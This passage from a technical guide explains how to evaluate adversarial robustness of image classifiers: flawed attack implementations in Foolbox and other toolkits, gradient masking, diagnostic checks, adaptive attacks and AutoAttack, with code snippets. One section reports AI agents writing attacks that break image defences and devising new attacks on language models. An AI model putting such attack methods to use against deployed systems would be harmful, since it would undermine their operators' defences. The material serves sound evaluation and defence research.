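| APGD, L-infinity | – | 97.5 | 96.2 | 77.5 | Did not run |
| APGD, L2 | – | 92.9 | 90.8 | 71.5 | Did not run |

Foolbox's FMN matches the inventors' code in L-infinity and L1, but not in L2, where it scores 48.0 on C5 and the original code scores 96.4. Both fooled the model on every image, so the difference comes entirely from the size of the perturbations and would not show up in a success rate. *AttackBench* gives no cause. Since the two versions match in the other distances, the fault is probably in the part of the code that only the L2 version uses. The results that made FMN look like a good first choice for L2 don't apply to Foolbox's version, so DDN is the remaining option.

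No toolkit is best for every attack. AdvLib supplies many of the top-ranked implementations, but its L2 PGD is the weakest in the table. On C5 it scores 29.4, compared with 86.4 for the Foolbox version and 94.9 for the Torchattacks version.

Toolkits also differ in speed. On C1, Foolbox's L-infinity BIM took 692 seconds and AdvLib's PGD took 261, although they made almost the same number of passes. AdvLib was probably faster because the search needs a separate budget for each image, and only AdvLib accepts different budgets within one batch. When the benchmark attacked one image at a time, BIM took 10.2 seconds and PGD took 10.0.

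### Brendel–Bethge's low rank

Foolbox's Brendel–Bethge attack has the lowest average in L1 and L-infinity and the second lowest in L2, after ART's BIM. (In L1, the summary table gives it 38, which repeats its success rate. The five models' scores average 23.8.) This is surprising for an attack that did well in two earlier comparisons, and the pass counts suggest that it hardly ever ran. These are its L2 results:

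| Model | Wrong without attack | Fooled by Brendel–Bethge | Backward passes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 5.2% | 5.4% | 0 | 26.5 |
| C2 | 61.0% | 61.1% | 0 | 40.9 |
| C3 | 10.1% | 81.6% | 178 | 78.5 |
| C4 | 34.5% | 34.6% | 0 | 4.3 |
| C5 | 7.6% | 8.6% | 2 | 4.3 |

The first column of percentages comes from Torchattacks' APGD, which stopped after one forward pass and so succeeded only on images the models already misclassified. Brendel–Bethge did hardly any better on four of the five models. It follows the decision boundary and needs a gradient at every step, so zero backward passes mean that it never took a step.

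The Brendel–Bethge attack has to start from a misclassified image. By default (`init_attack=None`), Foolbox tries random noise to find one. *AttackBench* reports that the original implementation crashes unless every image in the batch has a misclassified starting point. Foolbox describes its version as the reference implementation, so the two are probably the same code.

That would explain the results. If a model classifies all random noise as "frog", noise is a valid starting point for the nine in ten CIFAR-10 images that aren't frogs. The benchmark used batches of 128 images, and only about one such batch in 700,000 would contain no frogs. Nearly every batch would therefore crash, even though most of its images had a starting point. This is an inference from the pass counts and the reported crash, but it fits them better than a weak attack does. On C3, where most starts worked, the attack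 scores 66 in L1, 78.5 in L2 and 90.7 in L-infinity.

Users can avoid the problem by taking starting points from other images in the dataset. With the model, images and criterion from the earlier examples, and `other_batches` as a list of batches of ordinary images:

```python
start = fb.attacks.DatasetAttack()
for batch in other_batches:
    start.feed(fmodel, batch)

attack = fb.attacks.L2BrendelBethgeAttack(init_attack=start)
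raw, _, success = attack(fmodel, images, criterion, epsilons=None)
```

The images in `other_batches` should cover several classes, so that every attacked image has one in a different class.

The failed Torchattacks runs also show a fault in the benchmark. Its formula should give them a score of zero, but their published scores range from 56 to 71. ART's version of Brendel–Bethge, which also hardly ran, scores 0.5 on one model and 63.2 on another. Scores are therefore unreliable wherever the success rate is low, and an implementation's success rate and pass counts are worth reading before its rank.

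### Restarts, losses and gradients

The benchmark's best-known example is APGD on CIFAR-10 in L1, where the original code scores 90.9 and ART's version about 26. *AttackBench* attributes the gap to restarts, because ART starts the attack from five random points by default and the original starts from one. If ten runs of 100 steps use up the 2,000 passes, five failed starts on an image at one perturbation budget use half of them, and the search ends after two budgets instead of ten.

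Restarts may not explain the whole drop, because ART's APGD has the same restart default in the other two distances, where it scores 71.5 and 77.5. The 90.9 is also the score for L1-APGD, which corrects for the limits on pixel values. The results list that version only for the original code and AdvLib. ART's entry is plain APGD, so the comparison may be between two algorithms as well as two implementations.

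On ImageNet, the original APGD scores 36.2 in L2 and 39.1 in L-infinity, while AdvLib's version scores 95.9 and 97.0. The original uses cross-entropy by default and AdvLib uses DLR, but it is uncertain how much of the gap this explains because no run changed the loss alone. A gap of nearly 60 points is also hard to reconcile with CIFAR-10, where the same two versions are within about two points of each other. The summary table in the conference version of *AttackBench* lists the original among the implementations that match AdvLib's 95.9, which contradicts the 36.2 in the paper's text. Users should still set the loss themselves, since the defaults differ.

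A third difference is how the code computes a gradient. FAB and Carlini–Wagner both use the difference between two logits. A program can subtract the logits and make one backward pass, or make a backward pass for each logit and subtract the gradients. The second method gives the same result but takes three passes per step instead of two, counting the forward pass, so 2,000 passes allow 667 steps instead of 1,000.

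Some attacks crashed outright:

- The original Brendel–Bethge code fails as described above.
- Foolbox's L0 version of FMN fails in its projection step with an out-of-bounds error, so it has no score.
- Torchattacks' DeepFool fails on a batch if any label equals the number of classes.

*AttackBench* mentions five programming errors but describes only these three. The error in Foolbox's L2 FMN is harder to notice than a crash, because the attack finishes normally but returns perturbations that are too large.

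### A model with unreliable gradients

C4 uses a defence called k-winners-take-all, which keeps the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept and make the logits jump, so the gradient at one point poorly predicts the logits nearby. The next table compares L2 scores on this model with those on the undefended C1.

| Implementation | Score on C1 | Score on C4 | Fooled on C4 |
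|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, AdvLib | 96.8 | 95.8 | 100% |
| DDN, Foolbox | 98.0 | 83.2 | 100% |
| BIM, Foolbox | 97.4 | 82.2 | 99.8% |
| PGD, Foolbox | 93.6 | 70.6 | 99.7% |
| FAB, AdvLib | 96.9 | 1.2 | 98.2% |
| DeepFool, Foolbox | 67.2 | 0.9 | 100% |

DeepFool makes C4 misclassify every image but scores only 0.9, because nearly all its perturbations are larger than ε₀. Since C4's clean accuracy is 65.5%, this score means that the robust accuracy DeepFool measures averages at least 64.9% over all budgets up to ε₀, although the combined attacks reduce robust accuracy to zero by ε₀. Someone who tested this defence with DeepFool alone would conclude that it works at any budget of interest.

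DeepFool and FAB use the size of the gradient to estimate the distance to the boundary, and a misleading gradient can make that estimate far too large. APGD, DDN and BIM take only a direction from the gradient and set the step length separately. *AttackBench* found that nearly all top-ranked attacks do this, and that no first-place attack keeps a fixed step size. This approach does not guarantee a high score, since FMN also normalises its steps and Foolbox's version scores only 57.9 on C4.

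### DeepSec, an earlier case

Faulty implementations had already distorted a large comparison in 2019. DeepSec's project page, *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, lists 16 attacks and 13 defences, which the platform's developers reimplemented behind one interface. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) examined four of the attacks and one defence and found at least one significant flaw in each.

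On MNIST at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, DeepSec's FGSM succeeded on 30.4% of images. Carlini's implementation reached 66% on the same model. For JSMA, an attack that changes only a few pixels, DeepSec reported 76%, while the official code in CleverHans reached 95%. DeepSec also reported success rates of 75.6% for BIM and 82.4% for PGD at a budget where earlier work had reached 100%.

Carlini then ran DeepSec's FGSM 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. With that much variation, two single runs must differ by about 19 points to be significantly different at the 5% level, and DeepSec published no error bars. Plain FGSM involves no randomness, so something else in the set-up must have changed between runs.

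The flawed defence was DeepSec's version of Madry's adversarial training, which trained on clean images as well as attacked ones, used too small a network, and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. It measured as less robust than a weaker form of adversarial training, the reverse of earlier findings.

Even with correct code, the comparison would have been unsound. DeepSec generated its adversarial examples on undefended models and then tested the defended models on them, so no attack used the gradient of the defence being tested. It also averaged each defence's results over all attacks, although an attacker would use whichever one works best.

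In DeepSec, a one-step attack on the least likely class wrongly appeared stronger than its iterative version because their success rates covered different numbers of images. DeepSec counted only adversarial examples that had fooled the undefended model, which left 134 images for the one-step attack and 1,000 for the iterative one. Against Madry's training, the one-step attack succeeded on 39% of its images, or about 52, and the iterative attack on 16.3%, or 163.

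Carlini thinks independent implementations are valuable if their programmers compare them with existing code, which DeepSec's programmers had not done. Six years later, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) still warned in *Evaluating the Evaluators* against using off-the-shelf attacks without validating them. For a Foolbox user, the easiest validation is to run a second toolkit's version on the same model and a few hundred images, with the same loss, steps and restarts, and compare the distances image by image. If one version finds clearly larger perturbations on most images, it has a bug or a setting that the user overlooked.

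### Limits of the benchmark and its current state

*AttackBench* ranks implementations with their toolkits' default settings, except for the number of steps, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the code is wrong. Five restarts hurt an attack under a limit of 2,000 passes but can help when an evaluation allows more. The limit also hurts Carlini–Wagner, whose search for the constant c normally takes far more steps. Results at a single limit can't show which attack would do best with ten times as many passes.

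The reference solution is the best result from the implementations being ranked. A score of 98 therefore means that an attack's perturbations are close to the smallest known, which may still be far from the smallest possible. In the example with four images, suppose a new attack finds distances of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. Then ε₀ falls to 0.2, and the attack that scored 83% drops to 33%, although its results haven't changed. Real scores would also drop if a new attack found adversarial examples that all current attacks miss. Such misses are most likely on models like C4, where gradients are unreliable and the benchmark has no gradient-free attacks to check against.

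According to its April 2025 conference record, *AttackBench* was to have a continuously updated leaderboard. The benchmark can add an attack without rerunning the others because it stores every implementation's distances for each image. But its website still covers the same 20 attacks, 102 implementations and nine models as the paper, so an attack's absence doesn't necessarily mean it performed badly.

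Developers can now test their own implementation of an attack with *AttackBenchLib*, a Python library by Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues that follows the benchmark's procedure. It runs an attack on a chosen model and computes the statistics. It can call attacks from Foolbox and the other toolkits, including Foolbox's versions of FMN, DeepFool and Brendel–Bethge. It adds SuperDeepFool, a newer relative of DeepFool, but its list of attacks doesn't include sigma-zero, which ranked first for L0 in the benchmark. DeepRobust's attacks work only with Python 3.9 and an old version of the SciPy library, and Trebiani and colleagues mark DeepRobust's version of DeepFool as not functional yet.

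## Recognising an attack that has failed

Gradient masking can make an attack fail even when its code is correct. Adversarial examples exist near an image, but the gradient doesn't lead to them. This can happen with the k-winners-take-all model of the previous section, or with a model that has very large logits. The attack ends at images the model still classifies correctly, and the evaluation counts them as robust.

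### How a model loses its gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three forms of gradient masking that result from a defence's design: shattered gradients, stochastic gradients, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, often because some step of the model isn't differentiable. Suppose the two-class toy classifier rounds each pixel value to the nearest 0.1 before it computes the logits. The output now changes only in jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never moves from its starting point. But lowering the first value by 0.16 and raising the second by the same amount gives (0.34, 0.76), which the model rounds to (0.3, 0.8) and classifies as "dog". Rounding provides little defence, since it only increases the smallest L-infinity change that works from 0.133 to about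 0.15.

Stochastic gradients come from models that add noise or transform the image at random, so the gradient differs on every pass. Suppose raising one pixel value increases the loss at an average rate of 1, but the rate varies between passes with a standard deviation of 10. If the rate is normally distributed, the gradient for that pixel has the correct sign in only 54% of passes. Starting from the original image, PGD with 40 steps of size ε/30 would move the pixel about 0.1ε in the right direction on average.

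Vanishing gradients are typical of defences that process the image in a long loop. For example, a defence might run 50 rounds, each pulling the image towards the most similar of a set of typical images. If every round shrinks a small change to a tenth of its size, the gradient through all 50 rounds is 10⁻⁵⁰, which single precision stores as zero. A somewhat larger change could still bring the image closer to a typical image of another class, and the loop would then pull it towards that image. If each round enlarged small changes instead, the gradient would explode and overflow.

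Masking can also arise without any such component, so inspecting the architecture is not enough to rule it out. Training on one-step attacks can produce a model whose gradients point the wrong way, and *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking in fully differentiable models.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, that claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the model but offered no proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Their new attacks broke six of these completely, reducing accuracy to 0% for four and to 5% and 9% for the other two. The attacks partially broke the seventh, reducing its accuracy to 55%. Athalye and colleagues found no masking in the remaining two defences, which used adversarial training.

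### Checks before the attack

A year later, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for finding such failures. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) added six indicators that a program can compute. Two of them can be computed without running an attack, and ten images are enough.

The quickest is whether the gradient exists. With the model and images from the earlier examples:

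```python
import torch.nn.functional as F

x = images[:10].clone().requires_grad_()
loss = F.cross_entropy(fmodel(x), labels[:10], reduction="sum")
grad, = torch.autograd.grad(loss, x)
print(grad.flatten(1).abs().amax(dim=1))
```

A model with usable gradients gives ten positive numbers. A zero or an error message points to a non-differentiable step or a numerical problem such as a saturated softmax, and running the attack on more images would waste time.

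The other indicator measures how much the loss jumps around near the image. Pintor and colleagues draw 100 random points within a distance of about 0.001 and compute

V = average of |L₀ − Lᵢ| / L₀, capped at 1

where L₀ is the loss at the image and Lᵢ the loss at the i-th point. Such tiny changes should make almost no difference. V averaged 0.02 for an undefended network and 0.0006 for an adversarially trained one, but 0.41 for k-winners-take-all and 1.00 for a defence that transforms its input at random. Pintor and colleagues treat anything from 0.1 upwards as a failure. A single gradient from such a model is nearly useless.

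### Checks on the results

Once these two checks pass, the attack can run on all images. Its results should then pass the following checks, in this order:

| Check | Healthy result | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the budget in steps | Robust accuracy falls steadily | The attack misses examples that it found at smaller budgets |
| Remove the limit on the budget | Robust accuracy reaches 0% | The attack gets stuck, or there is a bug |
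| Compare PGD with FGSM | PGD fools more images | PGD stops at poor local maxima or has a bad step size |
| Compare with random noise | Noise fools almost no image that PGD missed | The gradient points in useless directions |
| Compare with a gradient-free attack | The gradient-free attack does worse | The model masks its gradient |
| Transfer examples from a similar undefended model | They succeed less often than a direct attack | The model masks its gradient |
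| Double the number of steps | Robust accuracy hardly changes | The attack has not converged |

The first check only works on the success table as Foolbox returns it, because the `cummax` line from the section on minimum-norm attacks carries each success over to all larger budgets and so hides this symptom.

With pixels between 0 and 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 lets an attack turn every image the same uniform grey, so no model can do better than guessing. A budget of 1 lets the attack replace the image with one from another class, so accuracy should be zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes a ResNet-20 that kept 16% accuracy under a momentum attack with this budget. The attack failed because the model's cross-entropy gradients were numerically zero, and using a different loss fixed it.

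Failing the unlimited-budget check does not always make an evaluation unreliable. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD without a limit on six published robust models. It failed on two to five images out of ten for five of the models, and on all ten for the sixth. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. That seems fair for the sixth model, which had a robust accuracy of 90% at a budget of 8/255. It is less convincing for the other five, because an unlimited attack can get stuck far from the original image without having missed an adversarial example within 8/255.

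The comparisons with noise and gradient-free attacks should be made image by image, because two attacks can each succeed on half the images but on different halves. An image that only the gradient-free attack fools is a good place to start looking for the fault. For random noise, Carlini and colleagues suggest testing about 100 images with a few hundred thousand samples each. Gradient-free attacks need many more model calls than PGD, sometimes over 100,000 per image. They also do badly on randomised models, so their failure on such a model doesn't show that the model is robust.

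Carlini and colleagues write that attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of one brightness level each. Pintor and colleagues look at the loss instead of the success rate, and flag an attack if the last ten steps account for at least 1% of its total progress.

Another of their indicators concerns Foolbox directly. PGD in version 3.3.3 returns the last image of its path, even if that image is not adversarial and an earlier one was. CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks had the same fault. On a smooth model this rarely matters, but with the original attack on k-winners-take-all it affected 23% of images, and with random input transformations 33%. A small wrapper around the network can record every success along the way:

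```python
class Recorder(torch.nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, net, labels):
        super().__init__()
        self.net, self.labels = net, labels
        self.fooled = torch.zeros_like(labels, dtype=torch.bool)

    def forward(self, x):
        z = self.net(x)
        self.fooled |= z.argmax(dim=-1) != self.labels
        return z

rec = Recorder(net, labels).eval()
watched = fb.PyTorchModel(rec, bounds=(0, 1), preprocessing=normalise)
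fb.attacks.LinfPGD(steps=100)(watched, images, labels, epsilons=[0.001])
print(1 - rec.fooled.float().mean().item())
```

This method works because PGD projects every image back within the budget before the model classifies it. It needs a new recorder for each budget and is unsuitable for randomised models, which may misclassify an image once by chance.

None of these checks can prove that an attack is strong. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat five warning signs from Athalye and colleagues as a sufficient test. Defences that inject noise into the network can mask their gradients without showing these signs. Conversely, Carlini and colleagues mention that their own list includes items that some of the strongest defences, including Madry's adversarial training, don't satisfy.

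### Planting an adversarial example

The test by Zimmermann and colleagues, which plants an adversarial example for the attack to find, has four steps for each test image:

1. Draw random points well inside the budget around the image, and others exactly at its edge.
2. Keep every layer of the network except the last, and train a new last layer to put the inner points in one class and the edge points in another. Skip the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
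3. Run the original attack on this two-class model. Every edge point is an adversarial example within the budget, so a failure can only be the attack's fault.
4. Try about as many random points as the attack made model calls. If these succeed nearly as often, the test is too easy to mean anything.

An attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of images. Nine of the 11 published evaluations that failed the test were of defences that other researchers had already broken. The other two failures led Zimmermann and colleagues to break those defences as well.

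One of these defences, by Sarkar and colleagues, had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but the attack used to evaluate it found the planted examples on only 4% of images. The code had left batch normalisation in training mode, the set-up mistake described earlier. With that mistake corrected and 75 PGD steps instead of 20, the attack found every planted example, and robust accuracy fell to 1% or less.

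The other defence, by Yang and colleagues, adds a detector that rejects suspicious images. The original attack did not account for the detector. Robust accuracy fell from 99% to below 12% under an attack that also imitated the internal features of an ordinary image to avoid rejection.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to move images away from the class the model predicted instead of their true class, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't catch this because its two-class model always classifies the original image correctly. In the other, random points succeeded on more than 75% of images, so the test was too easy. The test also needs adapting for models without an ordinary linear last layer. But failing it is strong evidence against an evaluation, and researchers can run it without first breaking the defence.

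### Getting a usable gradient

For a randomised model, the standard remedy is to average the gradient over many random passes:

gradient ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇f_r(x), with the sum over n random draws r

This is called expectation over transformation (EOT). For the noisy pixel above, averaging 100 passes lowers the standard deviation from 10 to 1, and the sign is then right 84% of the time instead of 54%. With 400 passes it is right 98% of the time. Foolbox has a wrapper that averages the logits, which has the same effect on their gradients:

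```python
averaged = fb.models.ExpectationOverTransformationWrapper(fmodel, n_steps=100)
_, clipped, _ = attack(averaged, images, labels, epsilons=budgets)
print([fb.accuracy(fmodel, c, labels) for c in clipped])
```

The last line uses the unwrapped model again because the real defence classifies each image from a single random pass. Repeating that line a few times shows how much the accuracy varies. Each attack step now takes 100 passes, so it is worth testing on a few images how many are needed. Carlini and colleagues also recommend first trying the attack with the randomness fixed to one value. If it still fails, something other than randomness is stopping it.

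For a non-differentiable step, the remedy is to run the step normally on the forward pass and replace it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If the step returns something close to its input, as rounding and denoising do, the approximation can simply be the identity function. In PyTorch this takes one line, where `clean` is the step in question:

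```python
x = x + (clean(x) - x).detach()
```

The right-hand side evaluates to `clean(x)` but has the gradient of `x`. This line restores the rounding toy classifier's old gradient of (−0.803, 0.401), and one sign step of 0.16 changes the prediction to "dog". Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation on the forward pass too made the attack much weaker or completely ineffective. The substituted gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps.

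*Keep It Real* (2025) shows how much the approximation matters. It tests defences that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. One defence, Hyperprior, kept 78.84% accuracy under PGD with its true gradients but 48.76% under PGD without access to the defence, which is a clear sign of masking. Accuracy fell to 10.94% with a straight-through gradient and to 0.98% with a U-Net (an image-to-image network) as the approximation. Other compression models, which produce more realistic images, kept most of their accuracy under the same attacks. Masking doesn't seem to explain their results, because the true gradient was generally the best choice or close to it.

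When gradients vanish in a loop, the attack needs a change of variable. It then searches only among images that the loop leaves unchanged, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

### Adaptive attacks

These remedies are building blocks for an adaptive attack, which is designed for one particular defence. In 2017 almost no defence papers included one, and by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues nevertheless broke all 13 of the defences they selected from three major conferences, without needing new techniques. Many of the original evaluations had reused an adaptive attack that broke another defence, without rethinking it for the new one.

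Their main advice is to keep the attack simple. It should be as close as possible to plain gradient descent on the whole defence, with a loss whose maximum corresponds to a misclassification. If the defence has many parts, the attack can often concentrate on one or two whose failure is enough to defeat the whole defence. A detector, for instance, may be easier to evade by matching the internal features of a real image from another class than by adding a separate penalty for detection.

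Pintor and colleagues applied fixes of this kind to seven defences, using their indicators to decide which fix was necessary. The table gives each defence's robust accuracy on 100 images. The Auto-PGD column shows the better of two runs, one with cross-entropy and one with DLR.

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD | Fixed attack | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 0% | 1% | Use logits instead of probabilities |
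| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 28% | 9% | Average over nearby points |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 0% | Average over nearby points |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | 0% | 100 steps instead of 10 |
| Detector by Yu and colleagues | 77% | 3% | 1% | Normalise the gradient, more steps |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 1% | Substitute a smooth approximation |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 3% | More steps, avoid the rejection class |

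A good automatic attack was enough when the original attack had only been badly tuned, as with the diverse ensemble. It overestimated robustness when the gradient itself was unusable, by 50 points for JPEG compression. Reporting only the better of two runs also makes Auto-PGD look somewhat more reliable than it is. On the detector, robust accuracy was 3% in the cross-entropy run and 68% in the DLR run, so someone who had tried only DLR would have greatly overestimated the detector's robustness.

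### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that looked unusually promising. Their "Ensemble everything everywhere" makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds noise to them, and passes them through the network together. Small classifiers attached to several layers each produce a set of logits. A rule called CrossMax then combines these:

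1. From each layer's logits, subtract that layer's largest one.
2. From each class's scores, subtract that class's largest score across all layers.
3. For each class, return the third-highest score.

The defence was meant to stop a single fooled layer from deciding the result. It needed no adversarial training and ran in a single pass. Its gradients also looked meaningful to people. When an attack started from a blank image and targeted the class "cat", it produced cat-like features. Robust models often have such gradients, so this seemed to be evidence against gradient masking.

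In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its official code and found severe gradient masking. When they plotted the loss around an image, it was full of spikes, most of which disappeared when they fixed the randomness. The original evaluation also scored only 60% on Zimmermann and colleagues' test. CrossMax contributes to the masking, probably because each class's score depends on only a few of the layers' logits at a time, and these can change from step to step.

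They therefore attacked a version of the model that replaces CrossMax with a plain average, and tested the resulting images on the real defence. The table shows robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 as they added each improvement.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
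| With CrossMax replaced during the attack | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With gradients averaged over random passes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more passes, a logit-difference loss and other tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a similar Auto-PGD attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

These results come from only 100 images, so the standard error is about three points at an accuracy of 11%, which is small compared with the drop of 51 points. Replacing CrossMax had the largest single effect on CIFAR-10, and no general-purpose attack would make that change by itself. Meaningful-looking gradients did not guarantee robustness, as an earlier defence, ME-Net, had also had them and proved weak.

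The first published results of the re-evaluation were also incorrect. The original version of the attack ran in several stages and measured each stage's perturbation from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so perturbations could grow to ten times the permitted size. Fort, one of the defence's inventors, discovered the bug. Zhang and colleagues now save the adversarial images to disk and check them with a separate script that contains only the original images and the original defence. Foolbox users can do the same with the clipped images, which would catch most errors that make a model look too weak.

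### Attacks written by AI agents

Language models can now automate some adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 "cannot be automated". In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues gave language models the code of 75 image defences and had them write attacks. An attack counted as successful if it reduced accuracy to less than half of its original value. An ensemble of agents broke 87% of the 24 defences written as teaching exercises and 37% of the 51 taken from real research code. The best single model named, Claude Opus 4, broke 79% of the teaching exercises and 30% of the research defences.

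The agents worked in the order a person would, first running the model, then making it differentiable, trying FGSM and extending it to PGD. In Carlini and colleagues' preprint of March 2025, the strongest agent at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 real defences running and made 22 differentiable. FGSM worked on 13 and PGD on 11. Some failures were due to old software, since no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow. Others were due to gradient masking. In one case, the agent replaced a non-differentiable step with a gradient that was simply the sum of the pixels, which gave the attack no useful direction. When PGD failed because it followed a masked gradient, the agent never found the right fix.

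These results are for models from the first half of 2025, so they are best treated as a minimum for what agents can do now. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents given a library of existing attacks on language models devised new ones that outperformed more than 30 earlier methods, and argues that every defence evaluation should include such a search. Such a search would already be cheap for image defences, since the 2025 agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. An agent's success is easy to verify by classifying its images again, but its failure is as ambiguous as any other attack's and needs the same checks.

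## Combining attacks into a suite

When one attack fails on an image, another may still succeed, which is why Rauber and colleagues wanted to keep the smallest perturbation that any attack finds:

d(x) = the minimum of d_a(x) over all attacks a

Here d_a(x) is the size of the perturbation that attack a finds for input x, or infinity if the attack fails. With a fixed budget, an input counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose three attacks run on ten images, all of which the model classifies correctly without an attack:

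| Attack | Images fooled | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 50% |
| C | 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 50% |
| All three | 1 to 7 | 30% |

For seven of the ten images, at least one of the three attacks fools the model, so its robust accuracy is at most 30%. Averaging the three results gives 50%, and so does taking the lowest. If a fourth attack fools the model only on image 8, the average rises to 60%, so the model looks more robust even though another attack has succeeded. The lowest single result stays at 50%, while counting image by image lowers the robust accuracy from 30% to 20%.

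Distances can be combined the same way, by taking the smallest one for each image. If one attack finds distances of 1 and 3 on two images and another finds 3 and 1, each attack averages 2, but the smallest distances average 1.

A bug in one attack can also affect the whole suite's result. If one attack exceeds the perturbation budget, the combined robust accuracy is too low, even if the other attacks stay within it.

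### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein turned this rule into a fixed procedure called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks in this order:

1. Auto-PGD (APGD) with the cross-entropy loss, for one run of 100 steps.
2. APGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps against each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. The minimum-norm attack FAB in a targeted form, again for 100 steps against each of nine classes.
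4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, for one run of 5,000 model calls.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that each attack runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones. This saves computation without changing what counts as robust.

The user supplies only the model, the images and the budget. APGD adjusts its own step size, and the DLR loss doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. FAB and Square Attack have few settings, and Croce and Hein kept them the same for every dataset, model and distance. They chose the targeted form of FAB because the ordinary form needs a gradient for every class at every step, which takes too much time and memory on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

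Randomised models need a different procedure. Croce and Hein average 20 gradients for each APGD step, use untargeted losses and leave out FAB, whose adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise can return them to the correct class. They also score each image by the attack that does best on average over five evaluations, so a single chance misclassification doesn't count as a success.

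### Square Attack

Square Attack changes part of the image at random and keeps the change if it helps. For an L-infinity budget ε, it works like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes, shifting each colour channel of each stripe up or down by ε at random.
2. Pick a random square and give each of its colour channels a new random shift of +ε or −ε.
3. Keep the new square if it reduces the correct class's lead over the other classes, and otherwise restore the old one.
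4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using smaller squares as the run goes on.

The attack needs the model's scores but not its gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it directly. On the toy classifier that rounds its inputs, for example, PGD fails. Shifting each of the two input values up or down by the full budget of 0.16 gives four combinations, one of which changes "cat" to "dog". Ten random tries include that combination 94% of the time.

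A real image has far too many combinations to try blindly, and following a gradient usually works better, so Square Attack is mostly a safeguard. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, since this suggests that the gradients are unreliable.

### The re-evaluation of 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model it was 0.03 points higher, but the published figure came from an attack that needed much more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps. AutoAttack also gave a lower figure in all nine tests of randomised defences, by more than 10 points in seven of them.

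These are some of the results for deterministic models:

| Model | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Madry's adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, defence by Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| CIFAR-10, defence by Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
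| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| MNIST, Madry's adversarial training | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

Wang and Zhang's defence had a published accuracy 20 points above Madry's, but its accuracy turned out to be 17 points below Madry's. Combining the four attacks also lowered its accuracy 2.2 points further than the best single attack did, because the attacks succeeded on partly different images. Averaging the results of the four attacks would give Pang and colleagues' model a robust accuracy of 31%, although its actual robust accuracy is 0%.

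Three of the four attacks failed badly on at least one model in the table. FAB, for example, fooled k-winners-take-all on none of the images the model had classified correctly. Targeted APGD was the most dependable, coming within 12 points of the best single attack on all 49 models. Square Attack, which is gradient-free, did at least as well as each of the other three on all nine MNIST models, so gradient-free attacks can be more than a safeguard.

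### A comparable suite in Foolbox

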